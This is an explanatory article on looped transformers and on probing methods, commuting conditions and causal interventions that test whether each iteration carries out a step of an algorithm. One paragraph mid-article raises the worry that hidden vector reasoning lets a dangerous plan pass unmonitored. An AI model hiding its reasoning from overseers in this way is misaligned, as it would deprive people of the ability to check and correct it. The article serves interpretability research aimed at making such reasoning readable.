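# Testing whether each iteration of a looped network carries out a step of an algorithm

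## What are looped networks, and what does an algorithm's trace look like?

A looped network is a neural network that applies the same layers several times in a row, each time taking its own previous output as its input. A looped transformer does this with the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Many textbook algorithms also repeat a short rule, updating a handful of variables until they reach the answer. This similarity suggests that each pass through a trained network's layers might perform one step of a known algorithm. Researchers test this hypothesis by comparing the network's internal numbers at each pass with the values that the algorithm's variables take on the same input.

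In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trace the looped transformer to the Universal Transformer of 2019. They describe the idea as largely dormant until looped language models with billions of parameters performed well enough to revive it. They consider it unclear what each pass computes. A loop might run an algorithm, or it might only use fewer parameters to imitate a deeper network.

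### From the transformer to the loop

A transformer works on a sequence of positions, each holding one token. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word, and in the small networks of many experiments it may be a single digit. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which in the networks of Sesodia and colleagues is a list of 256 numbers. Each layer in turn then rewrites these vectors.

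Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions in view, takes a weighted sum of vectors from them, and adds the result to the vector already there. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately and adds its result too. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes each part as the identity plus a correction, so a vector can keep old content while taking on new. After the last layer, the output layer converts the vector at a position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

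Now take a block of L such layers and call it f. A looped transformer computes

x(t) = f(x(t−1)), for t = 1, …, T,

where x(0) is the sequence of embeddings and the output layer receives x(T). One application of f is an iteration. The vectors x(t), one per position, form the hidden state that iteration t hands to iteration t + 1. The weights inside f are the same at every t.

The natural comparison is an untied transformer, an ordinary stack in which every layer has its own weights:

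h(ℓ) = g_ℓ(h(ℓ−1)), for ℓ = 1, …, L·T.

Both networks evaluate L·T layers, so they do about the same amount of arithmetic, but the looped network has far fewer parameters. Sesodia and colleagues count 3.22 million in a four-layer block that runs for eight iterations and 25.72 million in an untied stack of 32 layers.

Reusing one layer's weights can save parameters with little loss of accuracy. When Saunshi and colleagues trained networks to add 32 three-digit numbers, twelve layers with separate weights solved every test problem and a single layer solved none. A single layer looped twelve times solved 99.6%. Depth evidently mattered far more than the number of parameters on this task, but the accuracy doesn't show how the looped network computed the sums.

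A looped network can do something different at each iteration, even though every iteration uses the same weights. Saunshi and colleagues prove that one looped layer can reproduce any untied transformer with bounded activations, with each iteration matching one layer of the original. The looped layer needs wider vectors, and enough attention heads and feed-forward units to contain all the original's distinct layers. Whether a trained loop does something different at each iteration is an empirical question.

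Experimenters often add to the basic equation. For example, Sesodia and colleagues add a learned vector τ_t to the hidden state before iteration t to mark which iteration it is. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, allow for the same information by making the iteration number an argument of f. In at least one setting, the block can learn without the vector. Sesodia and colleagues' four-layer block learned its task from all five seeds (the random starting points of training) with the vector, and from three of four without it.

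The networks in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) also use input injection, which adds x(0) back at every iteration, so x(t) = f(x(t−1) + x(0)). Without it, the hidden state has to hold the problem as well as any partial results. Some large language models loop only a middle block, with ordinary untied layers before and after it.

Training usually scores only the last output. Sesodia and colleagues computed their loss from the final layer alone, and Saunshi and colleagues trained their adders directly on problem-answer pairs. Such training does not reward a network for passing through any particular intermediate value. If an algorithm's values still appear in the hidden state, in order, the network learned to produce them without being trained on them, which is what makes the experiments interesting.

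Language models commonly work through hard problems in a chain of thought, which is text that a person can read and check. A looped transformer keeps its intermediate work in vectors instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* argues that people do not yet know how to read these vectors, so a dangerous plan could pass unnoticed. Anyone who wants to check such reasoning needs to know whether the hidden states correspond to recognisable steps. The worry became topical in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* attributes "recurrent depth" to the model and reports that OpenAI admitted the model's reasoning is harder to monitor, while Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated accounts of the architecture as rumours.

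### Traces

A trace is the sequence of values that an algorithm's variables take, step by step, on a given input. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), a benchmark that generates written-out runs of thirty textbook algorithms, uses the word in this sense and notes that the older CLRS benchmark sometimes calls traces "hints". Here, a step is one update of the algorithm's variables, and an iteration is one pass of the network.

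The first example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the length of the shortest route from a source node to every other node of a graph. It keeps one estimate per node. At the start the source has the estimate 0 and every other node has infinity. In the version that Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, taught to networks, each step updates all nodes at once by the rule

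new d(v) = min( d(v), smallest d(u) + w(u,v) over all edges u→v ),

where w(u,v) is the length of the edge from u to v and every estimate on the right comes from the step before. Suppose that A is the source and that the graph has five one-way edges: A→B of length 4, A→C of length 1, C→B of length 2, B→D of length 1 and C→D of length 5. The trace is then:

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
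| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

At step 1 only A has a finite estimate, so only the estimates of its neighbours B and C change. At step 2 the route through C gives B a distance of 1 + 2 = 3, which is shorter than the direct edge. D's estimate becomes 5, the smaller of 4 + 1 through B and 1 + 5 through C. That 5 uses B's old estimate. B's improved estimate reaches D only at step 3, which lowers D's estimate to 3 + 1 = 4. A fourth step would change nothing. The temporary 5 makes the example useful because it is wrong as an answer, so there is no reason to expect a network to represent it unless the network's computation resembles this one.

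The same algorithm can produce a different trace if it updates nodes on a different schedule. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives pseudo-code that visits one node at a time, and each node uses its neighbours' latest values. If the order is A, B, C, D, the first round ends at (0, 4, 1, 5), which does not appear in the table, and the second ends at the correct distances, (0, 3, 1, 4). If C comes before B, one round is enough. All these runs are Bellman-Ford and end at the same distances, so a claim that a network runs Bellman-Ford has to specify the schedule.

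A network can also get the end of a trace right and its middle wrong. Veličković and colleagues used graph neural networks, which pass messages along a graph's edges and, like looped transformers, apply the same weights repeatedly. Their main training scheme scored the network at every step of the algorithm, unlike the usual practice with looped transformers. On graphs of 20 nodes, the best network correctly predicted 97.13% of nodes' predecessors on average over all steps, and 96.84% at the last step. A node's predecessor is the node before it on the best route found so far. The same design, trained on predecessors without the intermediate targets, was right about 95.56% of them at the last step but only 78.97% on average over the steps. The two networks' final accuracy differed by about one percentage point on these graphs, but by about ten on graphs of 100 nodes (88.79% against 78.84%).

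Sorting makes the point more starkly, since every correct sorting procedure ends in the same place. Insertion sort builds a sorted prefix from left to right: it takes the next number in the list and moves it leftward past every larger one. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2 the prefixes are

3; then 1 3; then 1 3 4; then 1 2 3 4.

Selection sort, which repeatedly picks the smallest number left, would instead give 1; 1 2; 1 2 3; 1 2 3 4. Both procedures produce the same final output, so only the intermediate prefixes distinguish them.

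A trace can record a run at different levels of detail. The CLRS-Text benchmark records the whole list after each insertion, which here gives 3 1 4 2, then 1 3 4 2, then 1 3 4 2 again because 4 is already in place, and finally 1 2 3 4. Two identical hidden states in a row could therefore mean that the network has faithfully copied that idle step or that it has stopped working. A finer trace records every comparison between neighbours. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses this level of detail, with one index for the end of the prefix and two for the pair being compared. At this level, the example takes five comparisons and three swaps.

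Mylonas and Spyropoulos also checked how closely a standard network follows the trace. They trained the official CLRS baseline, another graph neural network with repeated weights, on lists of 16 numbers, with the intermediate values of insertion sort among the training targets. They then applied the network's output decoder after every iteration on 64 test lists to see when a sorted list first became available. After four iterations, 32 of the lists came out sorted, whereas the reference algorithm finished none before step 14 and 59 only at step 15. The network's predictions of the intermediate values stayed poor throughout. Mylonas and Spyropoulos caution that the decoder was designed for the end of the run and that an early sorted list does not reveal which other procedure the network used. Still, the early sorting counts heavily against the idea that this network sorts by insertion.

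The third trace is the simplest, and much of the recent work on looped transformers relies on it. A permutation π on a set of nodes gives each node exactly one successor, and a walk follows successors from a start node s. After h hops the walk stands at

z_h = π^h(s),

which means π applied h times to s. In the version of Sesodia and colleagues the permutation forms a single cycle through 16 nodes. The network receives the cycle's edges in shuffled order, a start node and a number of hops, and has to produce the node where the walk ends. One of their examples starts at node 3 and asks for four hops. The walk visits 11, 6 and 2 and ends at 9, so the trace is 11, 6, 2, 9. Each hop needs the result of the one before, every intermediate node has a single correct value, and fresh permutations keep a network from memorising the answers.

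Even so, different algorithms can reach the same answer. On a cycle of 16 nodes, twelve hops forward end at the same node as four hops backward. A faster method would first work out where two hops lead from every node, then use that table to find where four lead, then eight, covering eight hops in three steps. Its variables are whole tables, whereas the plain walk keeps track of only the current node. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped network can carry out a shortcut of this logarithmic kind. For a related task, in which a network must hop backward p times through a sequence of letters, one layer is enough with ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 iterations, or seven iterations for 32 hops.

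The number of iterations also matters. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trains a two-layer block to find the node reached after eight hops, supervising only the final answer, once with eight iterations and once with six. The network with eight iterations could compute one hop per iteration. If the network with six answers correctly, then either some iteration covers more than one hop or the network uses a different method. "One step per iteration" is therefore too crude a hypothesis to test, and a usable one must specify in advance the algorithm, its variables and how many steps each iteration may take.

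## When does an iteration count as an algorithm step?

Three ingredients turn the hypothesis into an equation. The shared block F takes the hidden state h at the start of an iteration and returns the hidden state F(h) at its end. The algorithm's update A turns the current values of the variables into the next ones. The decoding rule D assigns values of the variables to a hidden state. An iteration carries out one step of the algorithm if

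D(F(h)) = A(D(h)).

The left side runs the network for one iteration and then decodes the result. The right side decodes first and then applies the algorithm's rule. This is called a commuting condition because it requires both routes to always end at the same value.

In the permutation walk, if D gives node 6 for h and the prompt contains the edge 6→2, then D must give node 2 for F(h). Each prompt has its own permutation, so strictly the permutation is also a variable, though no step changes it. The variables must include everything the next step needs. If D returned only whether the current node is odd or even, it could be correct after every iteration, but A could not be applied to the result, because two even nodes can have successors of different parity.

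The condition has to hold only for the states that the network visits on the prompts in question, not for every list of numbers that would fit into h. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) includes this restriction in a requirement called component equivalence, under which the two routes must agree with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a fixed distribution. The paper defines the requirement for each component of an ordinary network, and in a loop each iteration is a component.

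The tolerance ε needs care because errors can add up across iterations. If each of eight iterations breaks the condition on 5% of prompts, and the failures fall on different prompts, then 40% of prompts fail at some iteration. At 12.5% per iteration, every prompt could fail, so the condition guarantees nothing about the full run. Palumbo and colleagues therefore add a requirement called prefix equivalence, which compares the decoded state after the first k components, for every k, with the algorithm's own value at that point.

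### How much freedom the decoding rule may have

A hidden state usually still contains the prompt, so a powerful enough decoder could read the edges and the start node from it and compute the walk itself. For example, suppose the looped block does nothing, F(h) = h, and each iteration t has its own decoder D_t. If D_t performs t hops on the stored prompt, the decoded values match the walk perfectly, although the block has computed none of the hops.

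Using one decoder for all iterations rules out this case, since no node on the cycle is its own successor, but it isn't a full remedy. If the hidden states differ from one iteration to the next, a flexible decoder can infer the iteration from the state and again do the walking itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted alignment map (the rule that matches parts of the hidden state to variables) can match any algorithm perfectly to any deep network. In its experiments, even networks with random weights reached near-perfect scores. The paper recommends a linear map where there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise an explicit trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

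A decoder can also be too coarse. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks, which apply the same weights to each symbol of a string in turn, to recognise about 500 randomly generated languages. They then used the hidden states to predict the states of the smallest finite automaton for each language, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. Accuracy was not very high and fell as the automata grew, and nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Accuracy rose when they merged a few of the automaton's states into one.

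Merging states always makes the match easier, and an automaton with all its states merged into one matches everything. They therefore also measured transitional accuracy, which tests whether the decoded state changes as the automaton's rule requires. This is the commuting condition for a recurrent network. They found decoders that scored well on both measures after only a few mergers. These networks apparently tracked a slightly simplified version of the textbook automaton, and looped networks might do the same.

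### Several steps in one iteration, or none

An iteration that covers k steps satisfies

D(F(h)) = A^k(D(h)),

where A^k means k updates in succession. If the rate varies, each iteration t has its own number k_t, and k_t = 0 describes an iteration that leaves the variables alone. A step can also take longer than an iteration. The four-layer block of Sesodia and colleagues, run for eight iterations on eight-hop walks, needed about two iterations for the first hop and later made two hops within a single one. Over that slow start the condition applies to a pair of iterations, D(F(F(h))) = A(D(h)).

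This flexibility can make the hypothesis unfalsifiable. On a cycle of 16 nodes, every node can be reached from any starting node in 0 to 15 hops, so an experimenter who chooses each k_t after seeing the decoded nodes can fit any sequence, including random guesses. The schedule has to come from something other than the decoded nodes. One source is the training setup. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a loop's speed mostly matched the ratio of task length to iterations in training. But one speed may not describe a whole network. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, one trained model advanced mainly one node per iteration on some walks and mainly two on others, so a hypothesis about that model also needs a rule for which walks get which speed.

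### Four claims and the evidence for each

The statement that a network makes one hop per iteration can mean any of four increasingly strong claims, about presence, timing, use and update.

Presence means that the current node can be recovered from the hidden state. To show it, researchers train a classifier on the hidden states from some prompts, test it on others and check that it beats a control. Presence implies little about the computation. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a small network in which such a classifier succeeds even though the information it detects has no effect on the output by design.

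Timing means that the node of hop t appears at iteration t. Testing this requires taking a reading after every iteration and predicting which nodes will be absent as well as which will be present, because if all eight nodes were readable from the start, the right one would also be there at every iteration.

The network uses a variable if later iterations depend on it. Observation alone can't establish that, so an experimenter has to overwrite the part of the hidden state that encodes the variable, let the remaining iterations run and see whether the answer changes.

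Update means that each iteration computes the next value from the current one by the algorithm's rule. To test this, the experimenter has to set the variable to a value that the prompt would not have produced at that point, then compare the next decoded value with the result of applying A to the new value. Ordinary runs are not enough, because if the decoded node matches the trace after every iteration, both sides of the commuting condition equal the next node of the trace, and the condition holds however the network produced the sequence.

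A small example separates update from the rest. Five nodes form the cycle 0→2→1→4→3→0, and the task is to follow three hops from node 0. The walk visits 2 and 1 and ends at 4. Suppose a network computes the differences between successive node numbers on this walk, modulo 5, during its first iteration. The differences are 2, 4 and 3. The network stores them and adds the next difference to the current node at each iteration. An experimenter then changes the node after iteration 1 from 2 to 3.

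| | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 | After iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (network and algorithm agree) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Edit to 3, as the algorithm continues | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Edit to 3, as the network continues | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In this network, the current node appears at the right iteration, and later iterations use it, since the edit changes the answer from 4 to 0. But the algorithm's answer after the edit is 2. After the first iteration, the network never follows an edge and instead adds numbers that happen to be right for the walk it started on.

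The commuting condition therefore has to hold on some states that the network reaches only after an edit. Arbitrary edits could produce states unlike any that occur in practice, so researchers usually copy the state from a run on another prompt. In causal abstraction, the framework of Geiger and colleagues, they then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the outcomes.

If the other prompt has the same permutation but a different start node, copying the imaginary network's whole state also copies the stored differences. The network then correctly finishes the other prompt's walk, which appears to support the algorithm. A prompt with a different permutation is a stricter test, because the algorithm should continue from the copied node along the receiving prompt's edges.

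Sesodia and colleagues tried both kinds of swap on their four-layer block. With a shared permutation, the network finished the other prompt's walk in four of five seeds when the swap was late enough. With different permutations, the node that the algorithm predicts came up more often than chance in only one seed. The copied state may have held part of the planned route as well as the current node, as in the imaginary network, but the experiment can't show what it held.

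Palumbo and colleagues propose a complementary test, which requires an encoder that writes the algorithm's values back into a hidden state. The experimenter decodes h, applies A, encodes the result and lets the network continue, and the final answer should stay the same. A simple encoder writes only the algorithm's variables, so the replacement also erases anything else the state contained, such as a list of differences. They also object to tests that use only final outputs, since these don't measure the intermediate values directly. Good evidence for the update claim would include both the final answer and the value decoded right after the next iteration.

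### What else could produce the right answer?

Suppose a network with eight iterations correctly answers eight-hop queries on a cycle of 16 nodes. There are at least six possible explanations. The table shows which node would be readable after each iteration under each explanation. Here z_h is the node h hops from the start, and a dash means that no node of the walk is readable.

| Explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
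|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial walk | z1 | z2 | z3 | z4 | z5 | z6 | z7 | z8 |
| Packed walk, two hops per iteration | z2 | z4 | z6 | z8 | z8 | z8 | z8 | z8 |
| Pointer doubling, at the start node's position | z1 | z2 | z4 | z8 | z8 | z8 | z8 | z8 |
| Early answer, then idle (here from iteration 3) | – | – | z8 | z8 | z8 | z8 | z8 | z8 |
| Disguised deep stack | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | z8 |
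| Backward walk | z15 | z14 | z13 | z12 | z11 | z10 | z9 | z8 |

Every row ends at z8, so accuracy on the task can't be used to distinguish them. The patterns are idealised. A packed walk could make three hops in one iteration and one in the next, and a deep stack might show several nodes in quick succession near the end.

Pointer doubling, the faster method that builds tables for two, four and eight hops, is the easiest to mistake for a walk. In a transformer, each node's position can hold that node's table entry, which is a pointer to another node. Each position then looks up the position its pointer refers to and copies the pointer stored there. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer of this kind for a related task, in which each hop combines a permutation from the prompt with another that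 the network must learn. The transformer needs log₂ k + 1 layers for k hops, or four layers for eight hops.

At the start node's position, the number of hops covered rises by 1, 1, 2 and 4 over four iterations. Under a hypothesis that allows any rate, this would count as a walk that speeds up. But pointer doubling updates the whole table of pointers p by applying it to itself, A(p) = p∘p, and it satisfies a commuting condition with different variables from the walk's. Evidence for doubling would appear at the other positions, where every node's position holds a two-hop pointer after iteration 2. A serial walk needs no such table.

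Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, had ordinary transformers compute the result of a sequence of rearrangements of a few objects. They predicted what a probe would find for each candidate algorithm. If the network composes the rearrangements one at a time, a probe at layer l can read the running result for l positions. If it combines neighbouring groups, the probe can read the result for 2^l positions. For a sequence of eight, a probe at layer three could therefore read the result for three positions under the first algorithm and all eight under the second.

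Li and colleagues found that their trained networks consistently used grouping, in one of two forms, and found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. One form first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which takes only a few layers, and obtained the rest by grouping. So part of a variable can follow one schedule and the remainder another, and the table above doesn't cover every option.

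An early answer followed by idle iterations can look like a packed walk that has finished, but the two differ in whether the nodes before the answer can be read. In one seed of Sesodia and colleagues' two-layer block, which had 16 iterations available, the answer to eight-hop queries was readable by iteration 10. The network got 99% of these queries right, but a linear probe could not recover hops 2 to 7 at any iteration. Either the network skipped those nodes or it stored them in a form that a linear probe misses, so a failed reading is weaker evidence than a successful one.

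The disguised deep stack has a row because Saunshi and colleagues proved that a loop can reproduce any untied transformer, given enough width. In one 32-layer untied network that had learned the walk, Sesodia and colleagues found that no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers on four-hop queries. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then appeared between layers 26 and 30. If the layers are grouped into blocks of four, no node beyond the start is readable until the seventh of eight blocks. A loop that merely imitated this stack would show the same delay.

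On a cycle of 16, eight hops take equally long forward and backward, so only the identity of the intermediate nodes can show which way the network walked, not the number of iterations. Sesodia and colleagues tested twelve hops, where going backward needs only four. They scored each node by the accuracy of a linear probe minus that of a control probe with shuffled labels. In the two-layer block, all twelve nodes of the forward walk reached peak scores of 0.92 to 0.96, while the three nodes on the way back peaked at 0.29, which rules out a backward walk for that seed.

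### What a loop can express and what training finds

Many proofs show that a looped network can run an algorithm. Xu and Sato, for example, represent a computation as a graph in which each node computes a small function of earlier nodes. They prove that there is a looped transformer that evaluates the graph in a number of iterations proportional to its depth, the length of its longest path. Their assumptions limit how many inputs each function takes and how much memory the computation holds at once. The computation for an eight-hop walk that follows one edge at a time is one such graph, a chain of depth eight.

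Such a proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training reaches them. The same kind of proof also supports several rows of the table, including pointer doubling and the disguised deep stack. The constructions are still useful for stating a hypothesis, because each one specifies A, how the variables are stored and the number of iterations.

Wang and colleagues study a k-hop task that needs only log₂ k + 1 layers. They prove that a learner who sees only k-hop examples nevertheless needs a number of samples, or an amount of computation, exponential in k. The proof covers learners that use the data only through averages of limited precision, a standard stand-in for gradient descent. If the training data also contain shorter compositions, of lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent learns the task with a number of samples that grows only polynomially, whether the shorter examples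 come first or all lengths are mixed.

Sesodia and colleagues also relied on a curriculum, training on one-hop queries alone for the first 7,000 batches and then on gradually longer ones. Even so, the outcome depended on details that no expressivity theorem covers. The untied 32-layer network solved the task with none of five seeds at a learning rate of 10⁻³ and with four of five at 3 × 10⁻⁴. On a cycle of 32 nodes, one seed of the looped network mastered six hops, another mastered none, and a third mastered one.

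Training can also lead a loop to learn one workable algorithm rather than another. Zhang and colleagues trained loops to compute the running product at every position in a sequence of group elements, such as rearrangements of a few objects. A grouping method can solve all these tasks in logarithmically many iterations, and for some groups there is also a constant-depth shortcut. The loops that learned to multiply rearrangements instead worked serially, extending the solved part of the sequence by a roughly constant number of positions per iteration. Li and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary transformers on a similar task.

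When Zhang and colleagues only lengthened the sequences during training, the looped networks never learned the task for the 120 rearrangements of five objects. They learned it in some seeds for the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. The two tasks are in the same complexity class, so theoretical hardness can't explain the difference. When training began with an extended stage on products of just two elements, the networks learned the task for the full set of 120 in all ten runs.

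## How are the algorithm's variables read from the hidden state?

The networks that Sesodia and colleagues trained to follow a permutation hold 256 numbers at every position, and none is labeled as the current node. To find out whether the hidden state encodes the current node, researchers freeze the network, record its hidden states on many problems and train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the node from a state. Training a probe at every depth also tests when the node can first be predicted.

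### Rival strategies in a recurrent network

The method predates the current work on looped transformers. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used it in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'* to choose between two accounts of how a recurrent network does arithmetic. Their networks, which had a hidden state of 15 numbers, read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and were trained only on the value of the whole expression.

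There are two natural ways to work through this expression from left to right. The recursive strategy finishes each bracket separately and stores the unfinished outer results for later. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and tracks which signs apply. After the 3, the recursive strategy has computed 2 − 3 = −1 and the cumulative strategy has computed 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Both give −1 for the whole expression.

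Hupkes and colleagues computed both sequences of values for each expression and trained linear models, called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each sequence from the hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions for the cumulative strategy correlated with the true values at 0.95, and those for the recursive strategy at 0.52. The two strategies agree at the first number and again after the final closing bracket, so even the strategy the network doesn't follow should show some correlation.

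The cumulative strategy did not fit all the results. It requires remembering earlier signs only for expressions that nest to the left, yet the classifiers did very well on those and poorly on expressions that nest to the right. The predicted values also drifted a little at every symbol, whereas the strategy's total stays constant and then jumps. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy.

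In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to pretrained language models predicting the next symbol of a sequence generated by a hidden random process. They compared the predictions of 12 models with those of candidate algorithms and kept the three closest classes of algorithm before probing the layers. Their probe reads only the few directions along which the hidden state varies most, because a probe on the whole state tends to find quantities the computation doesn't use.

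### Fitting the probes

For a looped transformer, the experimenter follows the hidden state through the layers instead of through the symbols of an expression. The experimenter first runs the algorithm on each prompt and records the node the walk reaches after every hop. For the earlier four-hop example, the labels are 11, 6, 2 and 9. The experimenter computes these labels without using the network, so they do not depend on its behavior.

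The next choice is which token position to read. Sesodia and colleagues read the space just before the answer, because the network predicts the answer's first digit from there and can already attend to the whole query. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, constructed a transformer that computes a feature of each input at that input's position and then copies it to the next position. They also probed trained networks token by token and found copying there too. A probe at only one position can therefore miss a variable or detect it later than the network computed it.

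The experimenter then fits one linear probe for every combination of depth and hop. A linear probe multiplies the 256 numbers by a table of weights to produce a score for each of the 16 nodes, and picks the node with the highest score. A four-layer block run for eight iterations has 33 depths, counting the embeddings, so a four-hop query needs 132 probes.

If each depth has its own probe, a flexible enough probe could follow the path itself even when the block does nothing, as in the earlier example. Linear probes limit this risk because a weighted sum has little capacity to follow a shuffled list of edges from hop to hop.

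The test problems also have to be new to the probe. In this experiment, each of 5,000 prompts contained one permutation and five queries about it. Splitting the resulting 25,000 examples at random would put queries about the same permutation in both the training and test sets, so a probe could reuse what it had learned about that permutation. Sesodia and colleagues therefore fitted their main probes on 4,000 whole prompts and tested them on the other 1,000.

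Some of their other results still rest on an earlier round that split the examples at random. For one looped seed at four hops, they ran both the random split and the stricter one. With the random split, read only at the ends of iterations, the four nodes arrived at layers 8, 12, 16 and 16. With the stricter split, read after every layer, they arrived at layers 8, 11, 15 and 16. Rounding the stricter figures up to the ends of iterations makes the two sets identical, so the random split apparently did no harm in that case.

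### Controls and selectivity

A probe can score well either because the hidden state represents the variable or because the probe has learned the task from whatever the state contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to distinguish these cases. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so the probe could get the tags right only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

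The control changed their view of which probes to trust. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech but reached 92.8% on the random tags, which lowered its selectivity to 4.5. Cutting it to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech. Linear probes don't always suffice, though. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, neural networks remained more accurate than the simpler bilinear probe, which therefore missed some of the information.

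Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second-layer probe was more selective, at 31.4 points against 26.0. They suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer and that the probe relies on it there. The depth at which a variable seems clearest can thus depend on whether the experimenter subtracts the probe's accuracy on a control task, which matters for maps of onsets.

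Sesodia and colleagues use shuffled labels for their control instead. These labels follow no rule, so even a probe that memorises well can't predict them on new prompts. The control's accuracy never rose above 0.19, and chance is 1/16, or about 0.06. Their selectivity is therefore close to accuracy minus chance and, unlike Hewitt and Liang's, doesn't measure memorisation. This matters little for the permutation walk, because each prompt has a new permutation and a probe can't memorise a lasting link between a token and the right node.

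Other tasks need a control that preserves any structure a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same point in the reasoning the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same point. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the second control.

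Even a well-built control can mislead if the hidden state happens to contain information that helps with the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe predicted 74.48% of random part-of-speech tags correctly. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control accuracy measures the probe alone only if the representation contains nothing that helps with the control.

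Another baseline is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a network with untrained weights above ELMo's word vectors, so most of its accuracy on the trained network did not depend on learned use of context. Sesodia and colleagues found that probes on an untrained looped network stayed within 0.008 of chance at every depth and hop.

Their control is weaker than it looks. Their looped networks start training with the output weights of every attention and feed-forward part set to zero. If the control network started this way too, its block added only the iteration marker to the vectors, and the vector at the reading position was the same for every prompt, so no probe could have read a node from it. An untrained network with random, nonzero weights would be a harder test, since its attention would carry some information about the prompt to the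 reading position.

### The staircase

Sesodia and colleagues define the onset of a hop as the first depth at which its selectivity reaches 0.5, which corresponds to a probe accuracy of about 56% when the control is at chance. They plot selectivity on a map of depth against hop. A serial walk should produce a staircase on this map, with each hop's onset a little deeper than the last.

The table gives the onset layers for four-hop queries. All figures come from probes tested on new prompts. In the looped network, a four-layer block runs eight times, so layer 8 is the end of the second iteration and layer 16 the end of the fourth.

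| Network | Learning rate | Seed | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 | 10⁻³ | 42 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 43 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 44 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 43 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
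| Untied, 32 layers | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 44 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

At the higher learning rate, the first node is readable from the hidden state of the looped network with seed 42 by the end of iteration 2. The second becomes readable during iteration 3, and the third node and the answer during iteration 4. The untied network learned the task only at the lower rate, so the looped runs at that rate are the fairer comparison. In those runs the nodes also become readable in steps, somewhat more slowly in two of the three seeds. In every looped seed, the readable nodes appeared in the order of the walk.

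The untied network's nodes become readable much later, and from the second hop on never before layer 25. In seed 44 the answer became readable one layer before the third node, which would not happen if the network walked from node to node. The networks differ less consistently in how gradually the nodes become readable. The untied network with seed 43 took 13 layers to get from the first node to the answer, as many as the looped network with seed 42 at the same learning rate.

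Pointer doubling fits the looped results poorly. It answers a four-hop query using the nodes after one, two and four hops, and doesn't need the node after three hops at the position before the answer. In the looped network, that node was readable there in all but one of the seeds. The exception, seed 46 at the higher learning rate, answered only 65% of queries correctly.

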